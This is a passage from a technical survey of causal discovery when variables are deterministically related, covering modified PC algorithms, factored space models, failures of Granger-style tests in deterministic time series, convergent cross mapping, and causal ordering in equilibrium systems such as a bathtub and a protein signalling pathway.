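Glymour modified PC so that it ignores an independence if the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. In the example, the modified algorithm ignores Y ⟂ Z | X but accepts X ⟂ Z | Y, and returns X – Y – Z, which is correct for the chain but wrong for the fork. Casini and Baumgartner find the same error in their amplifier. The total gain contains all the information from the transistors that matters for the output, so the modified algorithm deletes the edges from the transistors to the output. They consider this worse than PC's own failure, because the resulting graph satisfies the causal Markov condition and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

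Jan Lemeire and colleagues test for information equivalence. X and Y are information equivalent with respect to Z if both depend on Z but each is independent of Z given the other. A search that finds this pattern can record X – Z and Y – Z as alternatives instead of deleting both. This is the most cautious fix, and for a boundary test it means reporting both {X} and {Y}. An analyst who wants a single answer could choose the simpler relation, here Y – Z, whose table has two rows instead of four. But the fork shows that the simpler relation need not be the causal one.

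Testing in the right order can help if the analyst already knows which variables are functions of others. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, combine datasets such as river flows from different catchments. The label of a dataset determines the catchment's altitude, so conditioning on the label would hide any effect of altitude. Their method first looks for links between the rivers and measured features such as altitude, then tests whether the label adds anything. They also assume that the features do not determine the label. With X as the label and Y as the feature, this procedure links Y to Z and then finds that X adds nothing. Giving measured features priority over the label makes sense when the label is only a name for a dataset, but would be unjustified if X were a physical variable.

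#### Looking for the sparsest graph

Li and colleagues instead look for the graph with the fewest edges that satisfies the causal Markov condition. Their method finds the deterministic relations, runs a fast approximate search that ignores independences caused by them, and then searches exhaustively among the derived variables and their neighbours. They assume that only the true graph and its equivalents have this minimum number of edges. To guarantee the right links to a variable outside a deterministic relation, they also require that the number of that variable's causes inside the relation be less than the size of the relation minus one.

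If only body mass index directly affects blood pressure, the condition holds, because only one of the three variables in the relation is a direct cause. If weight and height both affect blood pressure directly, two of the three are direct causes and the condition fails. It also fails for the chain X → Y → Z, where one of the two variables in the relation is a direct cause. The chain and the fork both satisfy the causal Markov condition with two edges, so neither is the unique sparsest graph.

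In simulations, this method and an exhaustive search generally did better than Glymour's approach and an ordinary greedy search. On a database of clinical trials with 32 variables and 4,194 samples, the method identified the relation between weight, height and body mass index. Another test used US census data that included annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant. PC disconnected both versions of income from age, sex and occupation. The new method kept links to all three, but it attached occupation to one version and age and sex to the other. This division has no causal meaning, since the two versions contain identical information.

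A preference for sparse graphs can also favour summary variables that have no effect of their own. Suppose weight and height each affect the heart, but the effect depends only on body mass index, which is calculated from them. A graph with one arrow from body mass index to the heart is then sparser than the true graph, which has arrows from both weight and height, even though calculating the index does not affect the heart.

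#### Using the sources of variation

In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) give conditions under which data determine the causal graph. They assume that every variable is a linear combination of its causes and of independent sources of variation, and that the way these sources mix can be recovered. Independent component analysis can recover the mixing if the sources are not Gaussian. Each effect must also contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks.

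The sum of two independent inputs meets this last requirement because it contains both sources of variation, while each input contains only one. Y = X mod 2 does not meet it, because X already contains every source of variation in Y. Yang and colleagues note that when there are only two variables and one is an exact linear function of the other, it is impossible to tell from the data which is the cause. Their conditions therefore allow some derived variables, but not a single variable paired with its own summary.

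### Factored space models

Factored space models also start from independent sources of variation, but they let variables be any function of those sources and do not require arrows between variables. Garrabrant (2021) developed the original version in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* to infer time order without starting from a given list of variables. If one considers every variable that can be defined on a set of outcomes, many are functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly. Garrabrant and colleagues later reformulated the theory in terms closer to ordinary probability.

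A factored space is a finite set of outcomes written as a product of smaller sets, called factors. An outcome consists of one value for each factor. A distribution factorises over the space if the factors are independent under it. The example needs two factors, U and F. U is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and F is 1 if a copying error occurs and 0 otherwise, so there are eight outcomes. X equals U, Y equals U mod 2, and Z equals Y XOR F.

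Every variable is a function of the outcome, so all variables have the same status in the model. A derived variable Y, which is a function of X, needs no arrow from X and no noise of its own.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X and Y both have the history {U}, and Z has the history {U, F}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. The histories of X and Z both contain U, so X and Z are structurally dependent.

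Conditioning complicates this because it can make the factors themselves dependent. If Z is 0, either U is even and there was no error, or U is odd and there was one. U can still take all four values and F both values, but only four of their eight combinations remain. Learning U now reveals F, because conditioning on a collider, here Z, makes its causes dependent.

The theory handles this with a condition called disintegration. A set of factors disintegrates an event if, within the event, the combinations of values those factors can take do not depend on the values of the other factors. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and disintegrates it. Given Z = 0, neither U nor F alone disintegrates the event, so the history of X is {U, F}. Given Y = 0, U can be 0 or 2 and F can be 0 or 1 in any combination, so each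 factor disintegrates the event by itself.

| What is known | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {U} | {U} | {U, F} |
| Y | {U} | empty | {F} |
| X | empty | empty | {F} |
| Z | {U, F} | {U, F} | empty |

Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their histories do not overlap for any value of the third. The table therefore shows that X ⟂ Z | Y and Y ⟂ Z | X, and that Z depends structurally on both X and Y without conditioning. No causal graph could represent these three facts together, but structural independence can because it does not obey the intersection axiom.

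Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are conditionally independent under every distribution that factorises over the space. They also show that it is enough for the conditional independence to hold under one such distribution and still hold after any small change to the factors' probabilities. This is because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

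An analyst cannot use the theorem to infer structural independence from a single distribution. If F is 1 with probability exactly 0.5, Z is independent of X even though their histories overlap. Inferring the factors from data still requires assuming that no such coincidences occur, which is a version of faithfulness.

The analyst also has to build exact functions into the model. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to convert any Bayesian network into a factored space whose structural independences match the network's d-separations. The conversion gives each variable one factor for each combination of its parents' values. For the chain X → Y → Z, X gets one factor, Y gets four and Z gets two, which together produce 256 outcomes. Y can differ from X mod 2 in some of these outcomes, so Y ⟂ Z | X is not structural. It becomes structural only if the analyst removes Y's four factors and defines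 Y as a function of X.

### Rule 90 without probabilities

In rule 90, the initial cells are a natural choice of factors. A finite stretch of them determines any cell's value after a few steps. After one step, cell 0 has the history {−1, 1} and cell 2 has the history {1, 3}. They share initial cell 1, so they are structurally dependent. If initial cell 1 is known, the histories are {−1} and {3}, so the cells are structurally independent.

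These results do not depend on the starting distribution, so the histories reveal the common cause even when the coins are fair and a test at a single time step misses it.

Histories also show when conditioning on a supposed boundary creates a dependence. After one step, cells −2 and 2 have the histories {−3, −1} and {1, 3}, which are disjoint, so the cells are structurally independent. Conditioning on cell 0, which lies between them, fixes whether initial cells −1 and 1 match, so neither of these factors can vary without the other. The histories become {−3, −1, 1} and {−1, 1, 3}, which overlap. If each initial cell is 1 with probability 0.9, conditioning on cell 0 raises the mutual information between cells −2 and 2 from zero to 0.042 nats.

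The same method locates the leak in the boundary from the previous section, where cells 0 to 4 formed the system and cell 0 was its only passive boundary cell. Given cells 0 to 4, the next value of cell 4 has the history {5}, which is also the history of cell 5 in the environment. The boundary therefore leaks under the structural definition, even for a known starting state, for which Critch's infiltration is zero. If cell 4 is also a passive boundary cell, the next values of cells 1 to 3 have empty histories given cells 0 to 4, so there is no structural leak.

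Structural independence requires independence under every factorising distribution, so it does not become trivial when someone knows the initial state. A distribution that puts all its weight on one state factorises, and all variables are independent under it, but independence under that one distribution is not enough. The test covers how the system would respond across all the initial states in the space, including states that didn't occur.

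However, the analyst must keep the known values out of the conditioning event. Conditioning on every initial cell makes every history empty, so every possible boundary passes the test. The same happens if the space contains only the actual initial state.

### Limits of the factored approach

The theorem above covers finite spaces, but physical models often use continuous variables. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theorem to general probability spaces. It considers all distributions that keep the factors independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under a chosen reference distribution. The analyst therefore still has to decide which events count as impossible, but not how probable the others are. An online post, *countable factored spaces*, instead extends the theorem to infinitely many factors, which are needed to model an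 endless row of cells.

A more serious difficulty is that the same set of outcomes can have many factorisations. Garrabrant counts four for a set of four outcomes, 1,681 for eight and more than 181 billion for sixteen. A set whose size is prime has only one. Every distribution also has a model with a single factor. In that model, all non-constant variables have the same history, so no two of them are structurally independent.

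In the example, one could replace U with two binary factors, one for whether X is odd and one for whether X is at least 2. These two features of X would then be structurally independent, whereas they share a history when U is a single factor. One could instead choose the second feature and the XOR of the two features as the factors, and parity would then depend on both factors. When X is uniform, its distribution factorises in all of these ways, so one cannot tell from data on X alone which is right.

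The choice of factors also affects the inferred time order. In this theory, one variable comes strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. With U as a single factor, X and Y have the same history, so neither comes first. With separate factors for parity and size, Y comes strictly before X, even though the example defined Y as a function of X. A researcher who sets each cell of a simulation independently has a good reason to choose the cells as factors. The choice is less obvious for a trained network, because its inputs, such as neighbouring pixels in a photograph, are usually not independent.

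Histories also grow as a system mixes. In rule 90, cell 0 depends on two initial cells after one step, four after three steps and eight after seven. After 1,023 steps, its history contains 1,024 initial cells and overlaps with the history of every even-numbered cell within 2,046 places. One step later, its history contains only two cells because all the other contributions cancel. Without such cancellations, histories generally grow until almost all variables in a connected system share factors.

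Structural independence either holds or fails, so a wall that lets through a billionth of the heat outside fails the test just as an open door does. Infiltration can distinguish the two cases, but its value depends on the starting distribution, so an analyst who finds a structural leak still needs a distribution to judge whether the leak matters.

One way to stop histories from growing is to treat the present cells, instead of the initial ones, as the factors at each step. Every cell's next value then depends on only two factors, and local boundaries become visible again. But this assumes that the present cells are independent, which is true in rule 90 if fair coin flips set the initial cells. After a biased start, the present cells are dependent because of common causes that the new factorisation leaves out.

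## Testing time series from deterministic systems

The usual test for whether X influences Y in a time series is whether X's past improves predictions of Y. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defines X as causing Y if the best prediction of Y from all available information has a smaller error variance than the best prediction without X. Transfer entropy instead measures the conditional mutual information between X's past and Y's next value, given Y's own past. Critch's infiltration is similar, but it conditions on the present state of the interior and boundary instead of the past.

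Both tests need Y's own past to leave some uncertainty about its next value. If Y's past determines that value exactly, no other variable can improve the prediction, and the transfer entropy is zero whether or not X influences Y. Granger wrote that his theory is not relevant for nonstochastic variables. In one of his examples, X at time t is bt and Y is c(t + 1). Either adding b to X's previous value or multiplying Y's previous value by b/c gives X exactly, so the data cannot show whether Y influences X.

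*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes two binary series that copy each other, so each new value of Y is the previous value of X and vice versa. Each series therefore repeats its own value from two steps earlier, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though every value comes from the other series.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) shows that transfer entropy can also shrink as a system approaches determinism. Suppose Y keeps its value at each step with probability 0.9, and X copies Y's previous value, also with probability 0.9. X and Y's previous value then have 0.368 nats of mutual information, and the transfer entropy from Y to X is at most 0.231 nats. If both probabilities rise to 0.999, the mutual information rises to 0.685 nats, but the transfer entropy is at most 0.012 nats, because Y changes so rarely that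 its previous value can almost always be inferred from X's own past.

### Two coupled logistic maps

The same problem arises in less artificial systems. Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, use a model of two populations that reduce each other's growth:

x' = x(3.8 − 3.8x − 0.02y)

y' = y(3.5 − 3.5y − 0.1x)

Starting from x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, the next values are:

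x' = 0.4 × (3.8 − 1.52 − 0.004) = 0.9104

y' = 0.2 × (3.5 − 0.7 − 0.04) = 0.552

Someone who knows the equations but sees only the two values of y can rearrange the second equation to recover the earlier x:

x = (3.5 − 3.5y − y'/y) / 0.1 = (3.5 − 0.7 − 2.76) / 0.1 = 0.4

The first equation then gives x' = 0.9104, and the second gives the next value of y as 0.552 × (3.5 − 1.932 − 0.09104) = 0.815. Two successive values of y therefore determine the third. Past values of x add nothing to the prediction, so the transfer entropy from x to y is zero, even though x drives y. The same calculation works in the other direction. Sugihara and colleagues say that Granger's test requires separability, which means that some information about a cause must be found only in the cause itself.

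A test may still detect the coupling because its predictions are imperfect. *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) applied a linear Granger test to this model. With 300 time steps, the test found the influence of x on y but missed the influence of y on x. With 3,000 steps it found both, but it used 23 past values of each variable, although two values of one variable are enough for an exact prediction. The test succeeded only because a linear model could not extract all the information in each variable's own past.

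*One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) warns of a false positive in a one-way version of the model, where x affects y but not vice versa. According to the paper, a Granger test would wrongly indicate that y causes x, because y's past reveals x. This would not happen with an ideal predictor, because x's own past already predicts x exactly, but it can happen if the predictor is too simple or the measurements of x contain errors.

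### Boundaries whose past determines the interior

Suppose x is the interior of a system and y is its boundary. A variable w in the environment bypasses the boundary and acts directly on x:

x' = x(3.8 − 3.8x − 0.02y − 0.05w)

The equation for y has not changed, so two successive values of y still determine x at the earlier time. Given those values, x has no remaining uncertainty, so its conditional mutual information with w is zero. If w follows a deterministic rule of its own, three successive values of y determine the current values of both x and w. The boundary's past then screens off the interior from the environment, despite the leak.

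Here the boundary's past determines the interior, so it would screen the interior off whether or not w acted on x directly. An analyst can test for this by predicting the interior from the boundary's past alone. If the prediction is exact, a conditional mutual information of zero is no evidence against a direct effect. The same problem affects proposals to build Markov blankets out of whole histories.

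Measurement error weakens the screening. In the example, an error of 0.001 in the second value of y changes the recovered x by 0.05, because the calculation divides the error by 0.1 × 0.2. The boundary's past then leaves some uncertainty about the interior, so the leak may become detectable.

### Averaging over an attractor

Dependence can also disappear when an analyst pools data from different states of a system. In the two logistic maps, x and y rise and fall together for some stretches and move in opposite directions for others. Over 1,000 steps, Sugihara and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.0054 between them.

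The 2026 paper *When Dependence Disappears* argues that nonlinear systems often violate faithfulness, or nearly do. Such a system may settle onto an attractor, the set of states it visits in the long run. If X raises Y in some of these states and lowers it in others, the effects can cancel in the pooled data. In the paper's example, predator numbers affect prey growth in opposite directions during two phases of an ecosystem.

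Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y equals X in one phase and −X in the other, with the phase independent of X. If the system spends half its time in each phase, X and Y are independent. If it spends 55% of its time in the first phase, their correlation is 0.1, which reaches two standard errors with 400 independent samples. At 50.5%, the correlation is 0.01, and reaching the same threshold takes 40,000 independent samples.

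*When Dependence Disappears* acknowledges that exact cancellation is relatively rare, but says that near-cancellation arises naturally from the geometry of the attractor, without finely tuned parameters. Effects that change sign are common in nonlinear systems, but they cancel only if the positive and negative effects have similar total weight. That balance depends on the system's parameters, so the claim is less general than it sounds, and the paper doesn't estimate how often the balance occurs. Andersen's appeal to natural selection at least gives a reason to expect balance in organisms.

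Even when opposing effects cancel exactly, the variables may still be dependent despite having zero correlation. In the single logistic map x' = 4x(1 − x), raising x raises the next value when x is below 0.5 and lowers it when x is above 0.5. In the steady state that typical trajectories approach, these effects cancel and the correlation between successive values is exactly zero. But a plot of each value against the next clearly shows the dependence, since values near 0 or 1 always lead to values near 0, and values near 0.5 lead to values near 1.

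The dependence itself disappears only if the effect of X varies with some hidden state about which X carries little information. The paper's formula assumes this, because it averages over the steady-state distribution of hidden states without conditioning on X. But on an attractor, X often carries information about the other variables. The paper describes the formula as heuristic.

Testing short lags may also avoid some of the cancellation. In the coupled maps, the direct effect of x on the next value of y is −0.1y per unit, which is never positive, but over two steps the sign varies. A small increase in x at the start lowers y two steps later by 0.033 per unit, while the same increase one step later raises y two steps after that by 0.379 per unit.

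The paper's appendix proves that in any strongly mixing system, which gradually loses all statistical trace of its earlier state, X now and Y k steps later approach independence as k grows. This is true even of a variable and its own later values, so the theorem does not show that a direct effect will be hard to detect at short lags. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* uses similar mathematics to explain the butterfly effect. A tornado may depend on whether a butterfly flapped its wings in the distant past, although the probability of the tornado is the same either way.

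The mechanism is therefore real, but the paper does not show that it is common. When a hidden phase causes the problem, measuring the phase solves it. In the numerical example, X and Y have 0.693 nats of mutual information given the phase.

### Sampling too slowly

If an analyst samples a mixing system too rarely, even neighbouring observations are separated by a long lag. In the map x' = 4x(1 − x), small errors double at each step on average, so an error of one part in a million grows to about the full range of x within 20 steps. An analyst who measures x to that precision every 20 steps would find almost no dependence between successive observations, although each exact value of x determines the next.

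Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that the problem does not require chaos. For example, when a power supply controls the voltage V across a capacitor with capacitance C, the current is I = C dV/dt, so the voltage over time determines the current exactly. But the average of V × dV/dt over any period is the change in V²/2 divided by the length of the period. If the voltage begins and ends at the same value, its correlation with the current is exactly zero. As the period grows, the correlation tends to zero for any bounded voltage that keeps varying.

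There is only one causal path here, so nothing cancels, and the result is the same for every capacitance. Faithfulness therefore can't be defended by arguing that violations occur only on a measure-zero set of parameters. The direction of causation is also ambiguous, because the equation is the same whether the power supply controls the voltage, which causes the current, or controls the current, which causes the voltage.

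With frequent sampling, an analyst can still find the connection between voltage and current. If the voltage is a sine wave, for example, a plot of voltage against current traces an ellipse. Kennaway also considers a voltage that varies smoothly but randomly, so that values more than one time unit apart are uncorrelated. If the samples are further apart than that, the recorded voltages and currents are all close to independent, and no statistical measure can recover the relation.

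The loss is gradual. Suppose C = 1 and the voltage is Gaussian, with variance 1 and a correlation of exp(−h²/2) between values h seconds apart. The voltage and current at any moment are independent, however often the analyst samples. But the correlation between the current and the change in voltage over the next h seconds falls from 0.996 for h = 0.1 to 0.68 for h = 1 and 0.024 for h = 3.

An analyst who included the voltage's rate of change as a variable would see the relation at once, but computing that rate from recorded voltages requires sampling fast enough. Kennaway's main examples are feedback controllers, where zero correlations persist even with frequent sampling.

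Slow sampling can also make the direction of a dependence harder to identify, even when the dependence remains detectable. Butler and colleagues note that a delayed effect can appear simultaneous with its cause if the delay is shorter than the gap between samples. Granger pointed out that a one-way influence can then look like feedback.

### Takens' theorem and convergent cross mapping

Sugihara and colleagues proposed a test for deterministic systems that uses the same redundancy that makes Granger's test fail. The test relies on a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981. If the states of a system form a smooth, bounded space of d dimensions, then 2d + 1 evenly spaced values of almost any measured variable correspond one-to-one with the full state. For the two logistic maps, d is 2 and 2d + 1 is 5, although the calculation above needed only two values.

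Like the measure-zero defence, "almost any" is a generic claim and has exceptions. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, has an attractor with two symmetric lobes. Its variable Z takes the same values on both, so we cannot tell from Z's past which lobe the system is on. Sugihara and colleagues note that adding even 0.01X to Z fixes the problem.

Their method, convergent cross mapping (CCM), tests whether x affects y by trying to estimate x from y:

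1. Choose a number E and a time gap τ, and describe each moment by y's current value and its E − 1 earlier values, spaced τ apart.
2. For each moment, find the E + 1 other moments in the data whose descriptions are most similar.
3. Average the values of x at those moments, weighting each by exp(−d/d₁), where d is its distance and d₁ is the distance of the nearest one.
4. Calculate the correlation between these estimates and the true values of x.
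5. Repeat with longer stretches of data and check whether the correlation rises towards a plateau.
6. Swap x and y to test for influence in the other direction.

For example, suppose E = 2 and the three nearest moments are at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If x was 0.40, 0.42 and 0.37 at those moments, the estimate is 0.402.

Inference runs in the opposite direction from Granger's. If weather affects fish but not the reverse, the fish record contains information about past weather, but the weather record lacks full information about the fish. In the logistic maps, recovering y from x means dividing by 0.02, the strength of y's effect on x, which is impossible if that effect is zero. Recovering x from y means dividing by 0.1, so measurement errors matter less and the estimates improve faster. Sugihara and colleagues therefore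 treat the speed of convergence as a guide to the relative strength of the two effects.

Step 5 helps separate influence from correlation. With more data, the nearest moments become more similar, so the estimates keep improving if y's past determines x. If x and y are only correlated, the estimates soon stop improving.

#### Evidence

Sugihara and colleagues first tested CCM on models with known equations. In a five-species model, three species interact with one another and also affect two others. CCM identified every link and its direction from 300 time steps, while linear Granger tests failed with both 300 and 3,000. In another model, random changes in a shared environment caused two fish populations to correlate, although neither affected the other, and CCM correctly found no interaction between them.

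They also applied CCM to a laboratory population of the microscopic predator *Didinium* and its prey *Paramecium*. CCM found influence in both directions, as expected, and the predator's effect was stronger. Finally, they examined Californian sardine and anchovy catches from 1928 to 2006. The results suggested that sea temperature affects both species but that the two do not affect each other. A linear Granger test implied that sardines affect sea temperature, an obvious error that CCM avoided. But no one knows the true relation between the two fish, so this case is weaker evidence for CCM than the models are.

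#### Known failures and later work

CCM can find influence in both directions when x drives y but y does not drive x. This happens if the driving is so strong that y loses its own dynamics and synchronises with x. In the extreme case where y' = x/2, each variable's past determines almost all of the other's. Sugihara and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2012, and *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) also reports that CCM fails to identify the direction of influence in this case.

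*Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) extended the method by testing different time lags. In the extreme case, y matches x one step earlier, and x matches y one step later. Since an effect cannot precede its cause, the second match does not count as influence from y to x. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) also uses delays, accepting a link only where its strength peaks. In a test on a chemical reactor, restoring the false links this rule had removed made predictions worse.

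A hidden common cause is also a difficulty. CCM can handle some shared drivers, as the fish model shows, but Butler and colleagues warn that a strong one can still produce false links. *Complete Inference of Causal Relations between Dynamical Systems* (2018) instead compares the dimensions of attractors reconstructed from the data. In simulations of three coupled logistic maps, this method correctly identified the causal pattern in every test case, including one with a hidden common cause.

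Butler and colleagues also list measurement noise, random dynamics, changing conditions and poor choices of E and τ as sources of error. *Tangent Space Causal Inference* (2024) checks whether the motion of one reconstructed system maps onto the motion of the other, instead of comparing values, but it assumes that differential equations generated the data. *When Dependence Disappears* goes too far when it says that unfaithfulness no longer threatens such methods, because they replace faithfulness with other strong assumptions.

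CCM is also a poor test of screening. If x affects y and y affects z, then z's past contains information about x even if x has no direct effect on z. Sugihara and colleagues accept this and treat causation as transitive. If x is the environment, y the boundary and z the interior, CCM would detect the environment's influence on the interior whether that influence passed through the boundary or around it.

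## Reading causes from data taken at a fixed point

The time-series tests in the previous section need data from a system that keeps changing. Researchers often have only one measurement from each of many similar systems, taken after each has reached a fixed point. Independences in such data can be exact and easy to detect but still suggest the wrong order of causes.

### A bathtub with two drain sizes

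The standard example, which Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon analysed in 1994, is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, simulate it with an inflow of 5 and these equations:

rate of change of level = 1.1 × (inflow − outflow)

rate of change of pressure = 1.2 × level − pressure

rate of change of outflow = 0.8 × drain size × pressure − outflow

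A higher level raises the pressure, a higher pressure raises the outflow, and a higher outflow lowers the level. At the fixed point, all three rates of change are zero. The first equation then implies that outflow equals inflow, the third gives the pressure needed to produce that outflow, and the second gives the level needed to produce that pressure.

| Drain size | Outflow | Pressure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
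| 1.2 | 5 | 5.21 | 4.34 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.81 | 6.51 |

If someone narrows the drain from 1.2 to 0.8, the outflow drops to about 3.8 within two time units. Water then accumulates and the pressure rises, so the outflow recovers, overshoots to about 5.6 and eventually returns to 5. Data from settled tubs show no effect of drain size on outflow, although drain size acts on outflow directly.

This independence holds for all positive values of the constants, so, as with Kennaway's capacitor, the measure-zero defence of faithfulness does not apply.

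Suppose an analyst measures many settled tubs in which inflow, drain size and the constants 0.8 and 1.2 all vary independently, and the logarithm of each is Gaussian with variance 1. Working with logarithms throughout, the analyst would find that:

- Outflow and drain size are independent, but given pressure they have a correlation of 0.5 (0.144 nats).
- Outflow and level have a correlation of 0.5, but are independent given pressure.

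The first pattern is typical of a collider, so the PC algorithm would draw arrows from outflow and drain size to pressure. The second rules out a collider at pressure between outflow and level, so PC would add an arrow from pressure to level. This gives the order outflow → pressure → level, the reverse of the equations, where level acts on pressure and pressure acts on outflow. Dash (2005) ran PC on simulated data from settled tubs in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* and obtained this reversed order.

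Outflow lowers the level directly by removing water. In the same data, however, pressure screens off the level from the outflow, which would mislead someone looking for a boundary into thinking that outflow affects the level only through pressure.

### Simon's causal ordering algorithm

An algorithm that Simon published in 1953 derives the order of dependence from the equations without solving them. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, extend it and prove what its output implies. For the bathtub, a version of the algorithm works as follows:

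1. List the variables in each fixed-point equation. The level equation contains only inflow and outflow. The pressure equation contains level and pressure, and the outflow equation contains drain size, pressure and outflow. Two more equations set the inflow and the drain size from outside.
2. Match each equation to one of its variables, using every variable once. The two outside equations take inflow and drain size. The level equation must then take outflow, which leaves pressure for the outflow equation and level for the pressure equation.
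3. Draw an arrow from each equation to its matched variable, and an arrow to each equation from every other variable it contains.
4. Put any equations and variables that lie on a common loop into one cluster, and add each equation's matched variable to its cluster. The bathtub has no loops at the fixed point, so each cluster contains one equation and one variable.

| Fixed-point equation | Source | Variable it determines |
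|---|---|---|
| inflow = outflow | rate of change of level | outflow |
| 0.8 × drain size × pressure = outflow | rate of change of outflow | pressure |
| 1.2 × level = pressure | rate of change of pressure | level |

The result is the causal ordering graph, in which arrows run from variables to clusters. Removing the equations gives the Markov ordering graph. In this example, that graph is inflow → outflow → pressure → level, with another arrow from drain size to pressure. Some systems allow several matchings, but all of them give the same causal ordering graph.

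Blom and colleagues prove that every d-separation in the Markov ordering graph implies a conditional independence, provided that each cluster's equations have a unique solution and the outside influences are independent. The bathtub's distribution cannot be exactly faithful to this graph, although they state that it is. Outflow equals inflow at the fixed point, so conditioning on inflow makes outflow independent of pressure, which the graph does not imply. A search can recover the arrow from outflow to pressure only if something else, such as rain, makes outflow differ from inflow.

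Suppose the tub's inlet is now under water, so that a higher level slows the inflow, and inflow = 7.17 − 0.5 × level. Inflow, outflow, pressure and level then form a loop, and their four equations must be solved together as one larger cluster. Narrowing the drain from 1.2 to 0.8 lowers the outflow at the fixed point from 5 to 4.34, so outflow is no longer independent of drain size.

### Why the independence graph does not predict interventions

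An intervention changes an equation, and the Markov ordering graph does not show which equation determines which variable. Suppose rain adds 1 unit per unit of time to the original tub with the wider drain. This changes the level equation, and outflow rises to 6, pressure to 6.25 and level to 5.21. The causal ordering graph predicts these effects because it places the level equation in the same cluster as outflow, with arrows from that cluster to pressure and level. Someone who read the Markov ordering graph causally would expect only the level to change, because level comes last in that graph.

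Doubling gravity changes the pressure equation, but at the fixed point the pressure stays at 5.21 and the level halves to 2.17.

Even "set the level to 6" can mean two different experiments. One uses a hose that adds or removes water as needed, which replaces the level equation. Pressure becomes 7.2 and outflow 6.91, and narrowing the drain to 0.8 now reduces outflow to 4.61. The other adjusts gravity until the level is 6, which replaces the pressure equation. With the wider drain, this takes 0.72 times normal gravity and leaves pressure and outflow unchanged. Only the second experiment matches the Markov ordering graph's prediction for an intervention on level. Iwasaki and Simon called that graph "the causal graph", which Blom and colleagues consider a misnomer.

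Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, turned this problem into an objection to causal reasoning from settled data. Dash asked whether intervening on a model and then letting it settle gives the same model as letting it settle and then intervening. For the hose experiment, the two models differ. Blom and colleagues trace the difference to the step from equations to the Markov ordering graph. In the bathtub, the order of the two operations makes no difference if one keeps the equations and records which rate of change each came from.

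Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, replies to Dash that such a system has two incompatible causal models, one for when someone holds a variable fixed and one for when they let it vary. He argues that neither is better, and that a model can be adequate even if it wrongly predicts the effects of interventions on particular variables. This is reasonable for asking how drain size affects an undisturbed tub. But a claim about a boundary often concerns what would happen if someone held the boundary fixed, and a model of the undisturbed system may get this wrong.

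### Perfect adaptation

A variable adapts perfectly if it responds to a lasting change in an input but later returns to its original value. The bathtub's outflow adapts perfectly to drain size. Engineers build feedback controllers to produce much the same behavior.

Blom and Mooij also use a model of a viral infection, in which the immune response grows at a rate proportional to 0.1 × (number of infected cells) − 0.25. It can stop growing only when the number of infected cells is 2.5, in the model's units. If the body's production of new target cells rises from 1.6 to 2.0, the number of infected cells at the fixed point stays at 2.5, while the immune response rises from 0.105 to 0.181. Data taken at the fixed point would therefore show no effect of target-cell production on the number of infected cells.

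Their graphical test for perfect adaptation compares two causal ordering graphs, one for the changing system and one for its fixed point. If a path leads from the input to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly. While the tub is changing, level, pressure and outflow form one cluster that drain size affects. At the fixed point, paths lead from drain size to pressure and level but not to outflow.

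The test assumes that the system settles and that a path in the first graph produces a temporary response. The second assumption is a kind of faithfulness assumption. The test can miss cases because the graphs depend on how the equations are written. Blom and Mooij describe a three-protein network in which the test at first fails to detect adaptation. When they replace the concentration of one protein with its ratio to another, the path disappears from the fixed-point graph and the test detects the adaptation. A path in the fixed-point graph may therefore only reflect a poor choice of variables, although a missing path is reliable evidence that an input has no lasting effect.

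### Reversed arrows in a protein pathway

Perfect adaptation may explain some puzzling results in biology. In the textbook account of one cell signalling pathway, the protein RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. Blom and Mooij modelled this pathway with ERK inhibiting RAS and the reactions that activate and deactivate ERK running close to their maximum rates. The rate of change of ERK is then approximately a constant times MEK, minus another constant, and does not depend on ERK itself.

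The ERK equation therefore determines MEK at the fixed point. The MEK equation then determines RAF, the RAF equation determines RAS, and the RAS equation determines ERK. The Markov ordering graph is MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, with an edge from the external signal only to ERK. In 500 simulated runs, the signal's correlation with ERK was 0.78, while its correlations with RAS, RAF and MEK were all below 0.03, even though the signal acts directly on RAS in the dynamics.

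The model also predicts, surprisingly, that drugs that inhibit MEK increase the amount of active MEK. If a drug makes each active MEK molecule 10% less effective at activating ERK, the amount of active MEK must rise by 11% to balance the ERK equation. RAF and RAS rise too.

Blom and Mooij then applied a simple search algorithm, Local Causal Discovery, to simulated data in which the strength of MEK inhibition varied. The algorithm searches for variables C, X and Y such that X does not cause C, C and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and C and Y are independent given X. It then returns the result that X causes Y. With inhibition as C, the result was that MEK causes RAF, not the reverse. This is partly right, because inhibiting MEK does change RAF through the feedback loop. But RAF directly activates MEK, and holding RAF at a new level would change MEK.

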